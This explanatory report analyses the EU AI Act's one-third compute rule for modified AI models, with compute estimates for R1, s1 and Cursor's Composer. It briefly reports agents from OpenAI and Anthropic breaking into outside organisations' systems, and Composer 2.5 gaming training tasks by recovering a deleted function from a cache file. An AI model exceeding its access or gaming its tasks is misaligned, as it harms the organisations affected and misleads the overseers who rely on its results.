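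The cost of adding a new ability to a released model depends heavily on whether the modifier has a teacher model. With reinforcement learning alone, the clearest signs of new ability in a large model come from a run with extensive further training. With a teacher, a small amount of data can be enough, and the original developer's tests would not show what its model could learn from a different one.

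### Questions that need facts

Neither view implies that reasoning training will help with every kind of question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources, and varied how long the models reasoned. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy. The same was true of three of the models distilled from R1. The clearest gains came from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which had too little room to finish their reasoning at the lowest settings.

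Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers, because the models attempted questions they had previously declined. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning became more than eight times as long, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined. In one example, the model suggested a date tentatively, then invented supporting details and stated the date confidently.

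Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the lack of progress. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, cannot be worked out from other facts. If I is the information about the answer that the model's weights contain, and m is the number of equally likely answers, then for any amount of reasoning:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday, m is 365. If the model learned nothing about it in training, I is zero and the chance of error is at least 88%. The bound does not apply to mathematics problems in the same way, because a model can often derive the answer from what it knows. Even on factual questions, some reasoning can still be better than none, but the benefit of additional reasoning levels off.

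These experiments varied the length of reasoning when the model was used, not its training. But by the same argument, reasoning RL on problems unrelated to the missing facts should not supply those facts. They have to come from another source, such as further pretraining, a teacher's answers or a search tool. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool for questions about hard-to-find information, longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than ten points.

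## What does the EU's one-third rule say, and what does crossing it require?

A regulator has to decide who is responsible for a modified model, even if researchers leave open whether training added a new ability or brought out an old one. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models", but the Act has no rule on when that happens or who must then comply. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, lists the original provider, the modifier or both as those who might have to comply.

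The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, set out the one-third rule. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the obligations they cover, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines while assessing each case individually.

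### A significant change, or a third of the compute

The Commission starts from the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A modifier therefore becomes a provider only if it makes a "significant change" to what the model can do, how general it is or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model is in that class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

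A modifier cannot easily tell whether a change is significant, so the European Commission adds an indicative criterion:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

Some developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission uses training compute above 10^23 FLOP as its indicator that a language model is general-purpose.

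The fallback is roughly the lowest value that a third of the original model's training compute would normally have, so it is strict on modifiers who don't know that compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^24 FLOP, while one who has no estimate reaches the line at a thirtieth of that amount. Making an estimate is therefore usually worth the trouble.

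The European Commission words the criterion differently in its website's answers to common questions about the guidelines. There, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. This makes the one-third threshold the test itself, rather than a sign of a significant change. Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue that a modifier who greatly improves a model with very little compute has made a significant change and is therefore a provider. It could not argue this under the website's wording.

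Lawyers have kept to the guidelines. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, gives an example of a company that stays free of these duties. The company both leaves the model's abilities materially unchanged and stays well below the "indicative" third.

The guidelines themselves could be clearer about whether the one-third rule has exceptions. On the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission gives exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. The Commission lists no such exceptions for modifiers. Someone who stays below a third probably has little to fear from the Commission in practice, because it states on its own website that the duties do not apply, but the Court would not have to agree.

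### Why a third, and why a ratio

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. It has not ruled out using benchmarks later.

The Commission set the threshold as a ratio because it wanted equal treatment regardless of model size, and in particular did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 3 billion parameters and a hundred times as much for one with 300 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. With a ratio, the modifier of a small model faces a lower threshold but also needs less compute to make the same change.

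The one-third ratio adjusts for a model's parameter count but not for how much data it was trained on. The Commission's examples include a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and one with 1.7 billion, trained on 36 trillion. Someone modifying the larger model reaches a third after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, while someone modifying the smaller one reaches it only after 12 trillion. As developers train small models on more data, they raise the threshold for everyone who modifies them. The fallback thresholds are fixed amounts, so they don't adjust for parameters either.

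For the fraction itself the Commission offers an expectation and no measurements. It expects that a modification of this size will change the model significantly, and it ties this to each duty:

- Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about the change, which justifies documentation.
- So much compute implies a lot of new data, which justifies the duties on copyright and training data.
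- The original provider of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk, so the modifier should assess it.

The three reasons explain why a large modification should bring duties, but they don't show that a small one leaves a model much as it was. Seven chip-hours of distillation training nearly doubled s1's score on AIME 2024, which suggests that a small modification can change a model considerably.

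On its website, the Commission calls the third a "high threshold" that will spare most fine-tuning and adaptation, in support of innovation. In the guidelines, it describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. Few modifications may meet it now, but more will as modifiers use more compute, and the Commission may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

### The stricter draft of April 2025

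Three months earlier, the AI Office, which supervises providers on the Commission's behalf, had proposed something different. Its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Line for an ordinary general-purpose model | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model | a third of the original's compute, or 3.3 × 10^22 if unknown |
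| Line for a model with systemic risk | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for every model | a third of the original's compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 if unknown |
| Effect of crossing | presumption that the modifier is a provider | indication that the modifier is a provider |
| Original and modification together exceed 10^25 FLOP | modifier has the systemic-risk duties if it can be expected to know the original's compute | no separate test for modifiers |
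| Further training by the original developer | a distinct model above the same fixed amounts | always the same model |

The change was largest for modifiers of big models without systemic risk. A third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times the draft's threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, based on DeepSeek's settings, which would have been enough to make an outsider a provider under the draft.

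Part of the difference comes from a change in the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. The draft set it at 10^22 FLOP, based partly on small models from universities and non-profit groups. The Commission later judged these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover and raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

The AI Office had included the test on combined compute because a modifier might push a model over 10^25 FLOP when nobody had been required to assess the original model's systemic risk. For example, a modification that uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. Under the draft, the modifier would have had the full systemic-risk duties. Under the final guidelines, the criterion indicates no duties, because the modifier has used only a sixth of the original compute. If it had used more than a third, it would have become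 a provider, and the presumption of systemic risk for models above 10^25 FLOP could then have applied to the combined total.

The rule in the table's last row treats a model's original developer differently from outsiders who modify it. The Commission counts anything the developer does to the model after its main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek's R1 therefore counts as a later stage of V3. An outsider who made the same changes with enough compute would have a new model and the duties that go with it.

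A customer can fine-tune a model through a company's online service without holding the weights, so it is not always obvious who the outsider is. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights potentially important. Anyone who downloads a released model and trains it on their own or rented chips clearly has that control.

### What a modifier who crosses must do

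A provider of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A modifier's duties are narrower, because another passage in the Act's preamble limits them to the modification. The documentation covers what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only the data the modifier used.

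A modifier does not have to document the original model's training data, and usually could not. A modifier who crossed the one-third threshold by reinforcement learning would describe its problem sets and training method. One who crossed it by continued pretraining on code would have to summarise the code and explain how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from such use.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source release | Model with systemic risk |
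|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on it | yes | no | yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Notifying the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | no | no | yes |
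| Cybersecurity for the model | no | no | yes |

The open-source exemption in the third column rests on the idea that a freely licensed model is already transparent. A free licence does not make the training data transparent, so providers must still supply the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Licences that allow only research use, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users, do not qualify. The licence may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

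A modifier can sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption, but loses it by offering the model only on its own platform if users have to pay or see advertisements. A modifier that starts from a freely licensed model may keep its improved weights private under that licence, but if it does so and crosses the one-third threshold, it has the full set of duties for an ordinary model.

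A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold starting from a model with systemic risk must do much more, because the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. It must state the compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it estimated the figure. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

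In the draft, the AI Office wrote that these risk duties require the modifier to do a new assessment of the whole modified model, not only the modification. The Commission dropped that sentence from the final text but still requires modifiers to meet the risk duties, so they probably still have to assess the whole model. For a small company, this could be far more work than the training was. The open-source exemption does not remove these duties.

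The modifier can argue that its model does not belong in the class because it does not match the most advanced models. The modifier carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

Any provider can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office. Providers that choose another way must explain how their measures meet their duties and can expect more requests for information.

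### No permission to train

These rules do not require a licence to train. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a modifier can use any amount of compute on a released model for research or prototyping without taking on a provider's duties, as long as the model stays off the market. A modifier with a systemic-risk model may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but does not need approval or have to wait for a reply.

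Placing a model on the market includes uploading its weights to a public repository, offering access through an online service and building it into an app, whether or not anyone pays, if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission also includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. For this reason, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. A bank that heavily modified a released model and used it to decide on loans could be its provider even if no one outside the bank had access to it.

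A company can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, and a second company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider. The exception that limits a modifier's duties to its own changes may not help this company, because it has made no changes.

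A modifier may have to comply before the original developer does. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anyone who crossed the one-third threshold by modifying one of these models today would be placing a new model on the market and, on the natural reading, would have to comply at once. The original developer might not yet have published the documentation that would help the modifier estimate the original model's training compute.

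### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a small modifier, the maximum fine is €15 million, which could be thousands of times the cost of the training.

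The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their risk duties. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than thirty providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the security and risks of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Modifiers who cross the one-third threshold must also publish such a summary.

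The enforcement made public has concerned original developers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson, responding to incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Recalling a released model would not reach copies people had already downloaded. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more details by late November.

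No published account of these requests names a modifier, but there may be one among the thirty or so recipients, most of whom remain unnamed. No company is publicly known to have become a provider by crossing the one-third line. The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines, though it has promised to review them when experience or technology makes that necessary. It can also change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, which would change the corresponding fallback threshold too.

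It would be difficult to find a modifier who has crossed the line without reporting it, because modifiers make the estimate themselves and those below a third don't have to report anything. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Until then, the AI Office has to rely on its own questions and on the tools that Mätzler says it has launched for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. It may get more time to impose fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft procedural rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

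## How do cheap modifications measure against the one-third line?

To apply the one-third criterion, a modifier needs to know how much compute went into its own training and into the original model's. The cheap runs on mathematics and code used between a few millionths and a few hundredths of the original model's compute. DeepSeek's R1 comes closest to the line if it is treated as an outsider's modification of V3, and one early estimate would have put it over.

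### What the Commission counts

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model is one, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

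The table applies both definitions to the steps of a typical modification. The Commission lists its exclusions only for the cumulative count, but they should apply to the narrower count too.

| Step | Ordinary model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes that update the weights | counts | counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | probably not | counts, including discarded data |
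| Generating synthetic data that is public | no | no |
| Training the teacher model | no | no |
| Training a reward model or PPO's second model | no | no |
| Testing the finished model | no | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no | no |
| Generating rollouts in reasoning RL | unclear | counts |

Someone who generates 100 private answers and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for generating all 100 in the cumulative count. If they publish the data, the compute for generating it doesn't count, because the Commission thinks the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A modifier who distils from R1 never has to count the compute used to train R1, only, at most, the compute R1 used to write the answers.

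The cumulative count also includes the compute used earlier to train any weights a model was built from. This makes sense for the 10^25 FLOP total, but it cannot apply to the compute "used for the modification", because the original model's training compute alone would put every modification over the one-third line.

Compute estimates may be off by up to 30%, in the modifier's best judgement. The criterion divides one estimate by another, so the errors can compound. If the modification's compute is 30% above its estimate and the original model's is 30% below, the true ratio is 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9, times the reported one. A modifier who reports 18% in good faith could be just over the one-third line. If the errors run the other way, a modifier who reports 60% could be just under it.

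### Do rollouts count?

In reasoning RL the model writes its own training data, called rollouts, and for an ordinary model it is unclear whether generating them contributes "directly" to the updates. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) use almost the same phrase and take it to include rollouts. They count any computation that updates the final model's weights, or that creates inputs for those updates if the inputs depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the current model writes them.

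One example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP, so a count that left out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The Commission's own wording, however, suggests that producing training data is not a direct contribution. The Commission discusses generating synthetic data only under the cumulative count, as something beyond the parameter updates. If producing training data were already a direct contribution, the Commission's two definitions would differ much less. The study's editors say its contents are not the Commission's position, and Erben and colleagues want more technical detail before anyone gives definitive guidance on reasoning training.

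For a run like R1-Zero, counting the rollouts at most doubles the FLOP count. On an ordinary model, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so counting generation adds a third. In Epoch AI's formula for V3, generation makes up half of the total. Counting rollouts matters more when a method discards most of its attempts. Cai and colleagues, for example, had a model try each problem 256 times to find 20 problems worth training on.

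For LoRA training, Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter and 6 for each trained one. A run that trains only a small adapter is therefore counted as using about two thirds as much compute as one that trains every parameter on the same tokens.

### The cases

Most of the modifications in the table below started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba says it pretrained them on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the usual formula gives 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gives 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's annex lists the same figure for an unnamed model of that size.

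The table also includes one step in the training of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from one of Meta's Llama models. In this step, called direct preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues put the step's compute at 5 × 10^20 FLOP and the Llama model's at about 4 × 10^25. The Llama model is the only base model in the table above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

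| Modification | Base model | Estimated from | FLOP | Share of original | Times below a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, best version | R1's 1.5B student | tokens | up to 4.6 × 10^17 | 0.0003% | 120,000 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B | chip-hours | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.0004% | 95,000 |
| Tülu 405B, preference step | Llama 405B | tokens | 5 × 10^20 | 0.001% | 27,000 |
| R1's 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | tokens | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.07% | 460 |
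| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | chip-hours | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.12% | 285 |
| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5B student | chip-hours | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.2% | 27 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | price | 7.4 × 10^22 | 2.1% | 16 |
| R1 | V3-Base | chip-hours | 1.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% | 6 |

The estimates for s1, SimpleRL-Zoo and DeepScaleR use the chip speeds and 50% utilisation from the Commission's own examples. The estimate for Open-Reasoner-Zero converts Akgül and colleagues' price estimate to chip-hours, then applies the same assumptions. Reinforcement learning rarely keeps chips that busy, so the true figures for the RL runs are probably several times lower. R1's share compares its chip-hours with those of V3's pretraining. The shares for Tina and DeepScaleR use the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the original. They would be slightly smaller if they included the extra training Alibaba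 gave its mathematics version, from which DeepSeek made the student.

Muennighoff and colleagues would have had to train on about 6 trillion tokens to reach a third of Qwen2.5-32B's compute. Their 1,000 worked answers contain about 5 million tokens, so they would have needed about 1.2 million passes. At 50% utilisation, that would take about 660,000 H100-hours and cost $1.6 million at the $2.49 an hour that Akgül and colleagues used, compared with less than $50 for the actual run.

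Counting the teacher model's compute would not bring s1 near the line either. Google has not published the size of the Gemini model that generated the answers. If it were as large as R1 and generated 5,000 tokens for each of the 59,000 questions in the original pool, the answers would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Adding this to the training run would still leave s1 about 20,000 times below the line.

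DeepScaleR would have come much closer to the one-third line if its developers had trained it less efficiently. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying R1's settings would take 70,000 A100-hours. At 50% utilisation, that is 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 23% of the original compute.

### Five estimates for R1

Estimates of R1's share of V3's compute range from 0.2% to more than a third. The table compares each estimate with the two thresholds an outsider might have faced. One is a third of V3's compute, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The other is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fallback for an ordinary model whose compute is unknown.

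| Estimate | FLOP | Share of V3's compute | Above a third of V3's? | Above the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's settings and an assumed 4,000 tokens per rollout | 6.3 × 10^21 | 0.2% | no | no |
| R1 without R1-Zero, from chip-hours | 5.1 × 10^22 | 1.5% | no | yes |
| R1 in full, from chip-hours | 1.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% | no | yes |
| R1-Zero, Epoch AI in early 2025 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 19% | no | yes |
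| The same, if the second RL run cost as much | 1.2 × 10^24 | 37% | yes | yes |

The 1.5% and 5.5% estimates differ in which hours they include. V3 is an ordinary model under the AI Act, so only updates to the model itself count. R1 contains none of R1-Zero's weights, so on a strict reading the 101,000 chip-hours spent on R1-Zero don't count, and the 5,000 hours spent generating fine-tuning data probably don't either. That leaves the 41,000 hours listed for R1 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. Some of those went into an intermediate model whose weights DeepSeek also discarded.

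Epoch AI's figures are much higher because of its guess at the batch size, and its preferred estimate for all of R1 was closer to 19% than 37%. Still, a regulator relying on the best public analysis in early 2025 could have concluded that an outsider doing the same work had crossed the line. Erben and colleagues put R1's post-training at about 20% of its compute budget, close to Epoch AI's preferred estimate, and treated this as a sign of how quickly training was changing.

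The criterion is in FLOP, so the token-based estimate is the most relevant, although it covers only R1-Zero. Scaling it up by chip-hours to include the rest of R1 gives about 0.3%. To reach a third, rollouts would have to be about a hundred times longer than the assumed 4,000 tokens, far beyond the limit DeepSeek set. R1 reaches a sixth of the one-third line by chip-hours, and probably less than a hundredth of it by FLOP.

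To catch errors, Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two compute estimates, one from hardware and one from tokens. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the 23 cases they examined, and they suggest that regulators look more closely when the difference is large. But for R1-Zero, the estimates differ about twentyfold if one assumes the same utilisation as in pretraining. Reasoning RL would therefore routinely trigger this check unless modifiers measured their utilisation. The Commission lets modifiers choose either method, and one that kept a record of its tokens has good reason to use the token method.

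### When nobody knows the original's compute

Outsiders can work out V3's compute because DeepSeek published its active parameter count and the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had released only the weights, and outsiders could not estimate the compute, the fallback threshold would apply. R1's training, at 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP by chip-hours, would then be more than five times the limit, instead of one-sixth of the limit based on V3's compute. An outsider who made the same modification would have a provider's duties only because DeepSeek had published less.

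The fallback would also apply to some of the smaller runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter run used about twice the fallback threshold, on the estimate above. The Commission excludes the part of that compute used to train PPO's second model, but the rest is probably still above 3.3 × 10^22. The 70,000-hour run that Luo and colleagues avoided would also have been just over the threshold. At 50% utilisation, a modifier would reach it after about 19,000 H100-hours, which cost about $47,000.

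This could happen quite often, because a model's weights show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it was trained on. The Commission's own examples of small language models range from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, so a guess based on similar models could be wrong by far more than 30%. To show that a modification is below a third of the original compute, a modifier would need only a safe minimum for that compute, not a precise figure. The Commission does not say whether it would accept a minimum as an estimate.

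The open-source exemption makes the problem worse. It removes the duty to document training, and the information on architecture and use that developers must still publish does not include the number of tokens. People who modify released models are therefore the most likely to need the fallback, and they cannot make the developer disclose more.

The fallback also jumps a hundredfold at the systemic-risk threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but nobody outside the company knows that figure, a modifier reaches the line at 0.4% of the original compute. If the model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the Commission classes it as a systemic-risk model, the line is at 30%. Relative to model size, the test is strictest for the largest models not classed as systemic-risk.

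A change to the 10^25 threshold would move this jump. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that the authorities can focus on the most advanced models. Models between the two values would then count as ordinary. For those whose compute is unknown, the fallback would drop from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, unless the Commission changed that rule as well.

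### Why small amounts of data can change a model so much

The one-third criterion in effect compares numbers of training tokens, so it treats the amount of data as the measure of how much a model has changed. This works best for pretraining, where more compute reliably makes a model better at predicting the next token. Erben and colleagues report that the link between compute and ability is weaker after pretraining, when compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent but predicts performance on any particular task poorly. One of their examples is a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose GSM8K score rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute.

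The runs on Qwen2.5-32B are a sharper example of this. By the table's estimates, Open-Reasoner-Zero used roughly 6,000 times as much compute as s1 to reach about the same score on AIME 2024. The main difference is that s1 learned from a teacher model, and the amount of compute does not show where the training data came from.

The criterion can also err in the other direction. Someone who continued pretraining on ordinary web text until they had used a third of the original compute would meet it, unlike the makers of s1, but would raise the model's total compute by a factor of only 1.33. Erben and colleagues note that compute thresholds work on the scale of tenfold differences, so the resulting model might be only a little better than the original.

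The amount of data is a reasonable measure for some duties. A provider has to summarise its training data and respect copyright, and with 1,000 questions there is little to summarise. Measuring by amount is hardest to justify for systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not foresee the effects of a very large modification, but the developer may be no better able to foresee those of a small one if the teacher model did not exist at release. Erben and colleagues point out that preference training uses very little compute but can strengthen abilities that matter for systemic risk, so they want the authorities to be able to ask for details even when the amount of compute is small.

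### Chains of modifiers

Modifiers often start from models that others have already modified. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on R1's answers, and Luo and colleagues then trained the result with reinforcement learning to make DeepScaleR. Khan and colleagues used DeepScaleR as the base for their one-chip run. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used about 0.07% as much compute as training the original model, and the reinforcement learning used about 1.2%. The one-chip run added almost nothing, so the three modifications together used less than 1.5%.

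When someone modifies an already modified model, each modifier seems to count only its own training. The Commission does not say which model is the "original model" in that case. If DeepSeek's changes were too small to make a new model, the natural reading is that the original is still Alibaba's.

According to Orrick, the guidelines also leave open whether a modifier has to add up the compute from its own successive changes. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total because the Commission emphasises a model's whole lifecycle and its cumulative compute. A company that repeatedly made modifications as large as R1, at 5.5% each, would cross the line on the seventh run if the runs were counted together, but would never cross it if they were counted separately.

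A series of companies could push an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class without any of them meeting the one-third criterion. Suppose each in turn trained V3 further, using slightly less than a third of its original 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The seventh would bring the total above 10^25. If each company could instead use almost a third of all the compute used before it, the fourth would pass that threshold. The AI Office's April 2025 draft had a test for combined compute that could have covered the last company, but the Commission left it out of the final guidelines. Each company would spend about $1.8 million at DeepSeek's assumed price for chips, so this problem is more likely to come from well-funded companies than from hobbyists.

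Modifiers can also merge two versions of the same base model by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merged model. Read literally, this could count the base model twice and put the modifier over the one-third line without any training. Erben and colleagues would count the base model once and add only the compute used for each version's separate training.

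Adding up the compute along a chain of modifications would do little to address gains made with small amounts of compute, since the DeepScaleR chain's total would still be less than one-twentieth of the one-third line. Part of the reason is that each modifier reduces the compute the next one needs. Luo and colleagues, for example, needed less compute partly because of DeepSeek's earlier distillation. Such a rule would also need records that may not exist, because modifiers below the line do not have to report their compute.

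## Who does cross the line?

The cheap runs stay far below the one-third line, but Cursor's published figures put it far above. Cursor built its programming models Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5, released in May, from Moonshot AI's released model Kimi K2.5, and says that most of the compute behind each was its own. If its figures are accurate, the modification behind Composer 2 used about three times the original model's training compute, or nine times the amount at which a modifier becomes a provider. No authority has publicly treated Cursor as a provider.

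### What Cursor did to Kimi K2.5

Cursor chose its base model partly by testing how well the candidates predicted the company's own code. It then continued pretraining the model on code, using most of the compute on 32,000-token sequences. A shorter phase used 256,000-token sequences, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.

Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a reproduction of its own product. Each rollout had a separate virtual machine containing a codebase, and the model had the same tools as Cursor's users. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well made, and Cursor deducted points for annoying habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model ran short of context, it summarised its work and continued from the summary. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned what to keep in them.

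Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a larger version of the same programme, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. The model sometimes found ways around the task, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with a cap of 32,768 for R1-Zero, which helps explain why this training costs so much more than the mathematics runs.

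The table gives Cursor's reported scores. CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, and version 3.1 is harder than version 3. The other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | – | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

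The 25-point gain on CursorBench 3 put Composer 2 between two of the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and GPT-5.4 (63.9%). But Cursor trained the model in the same software it used for the test, on similar work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the 73.0% that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5 with Moonshot's own software.

The case for a real improvement is stronger for Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on its index of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at their highest settings in their own companies' tools, but Composer 2.5 beat both at their lower settings.

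### How the base model came out

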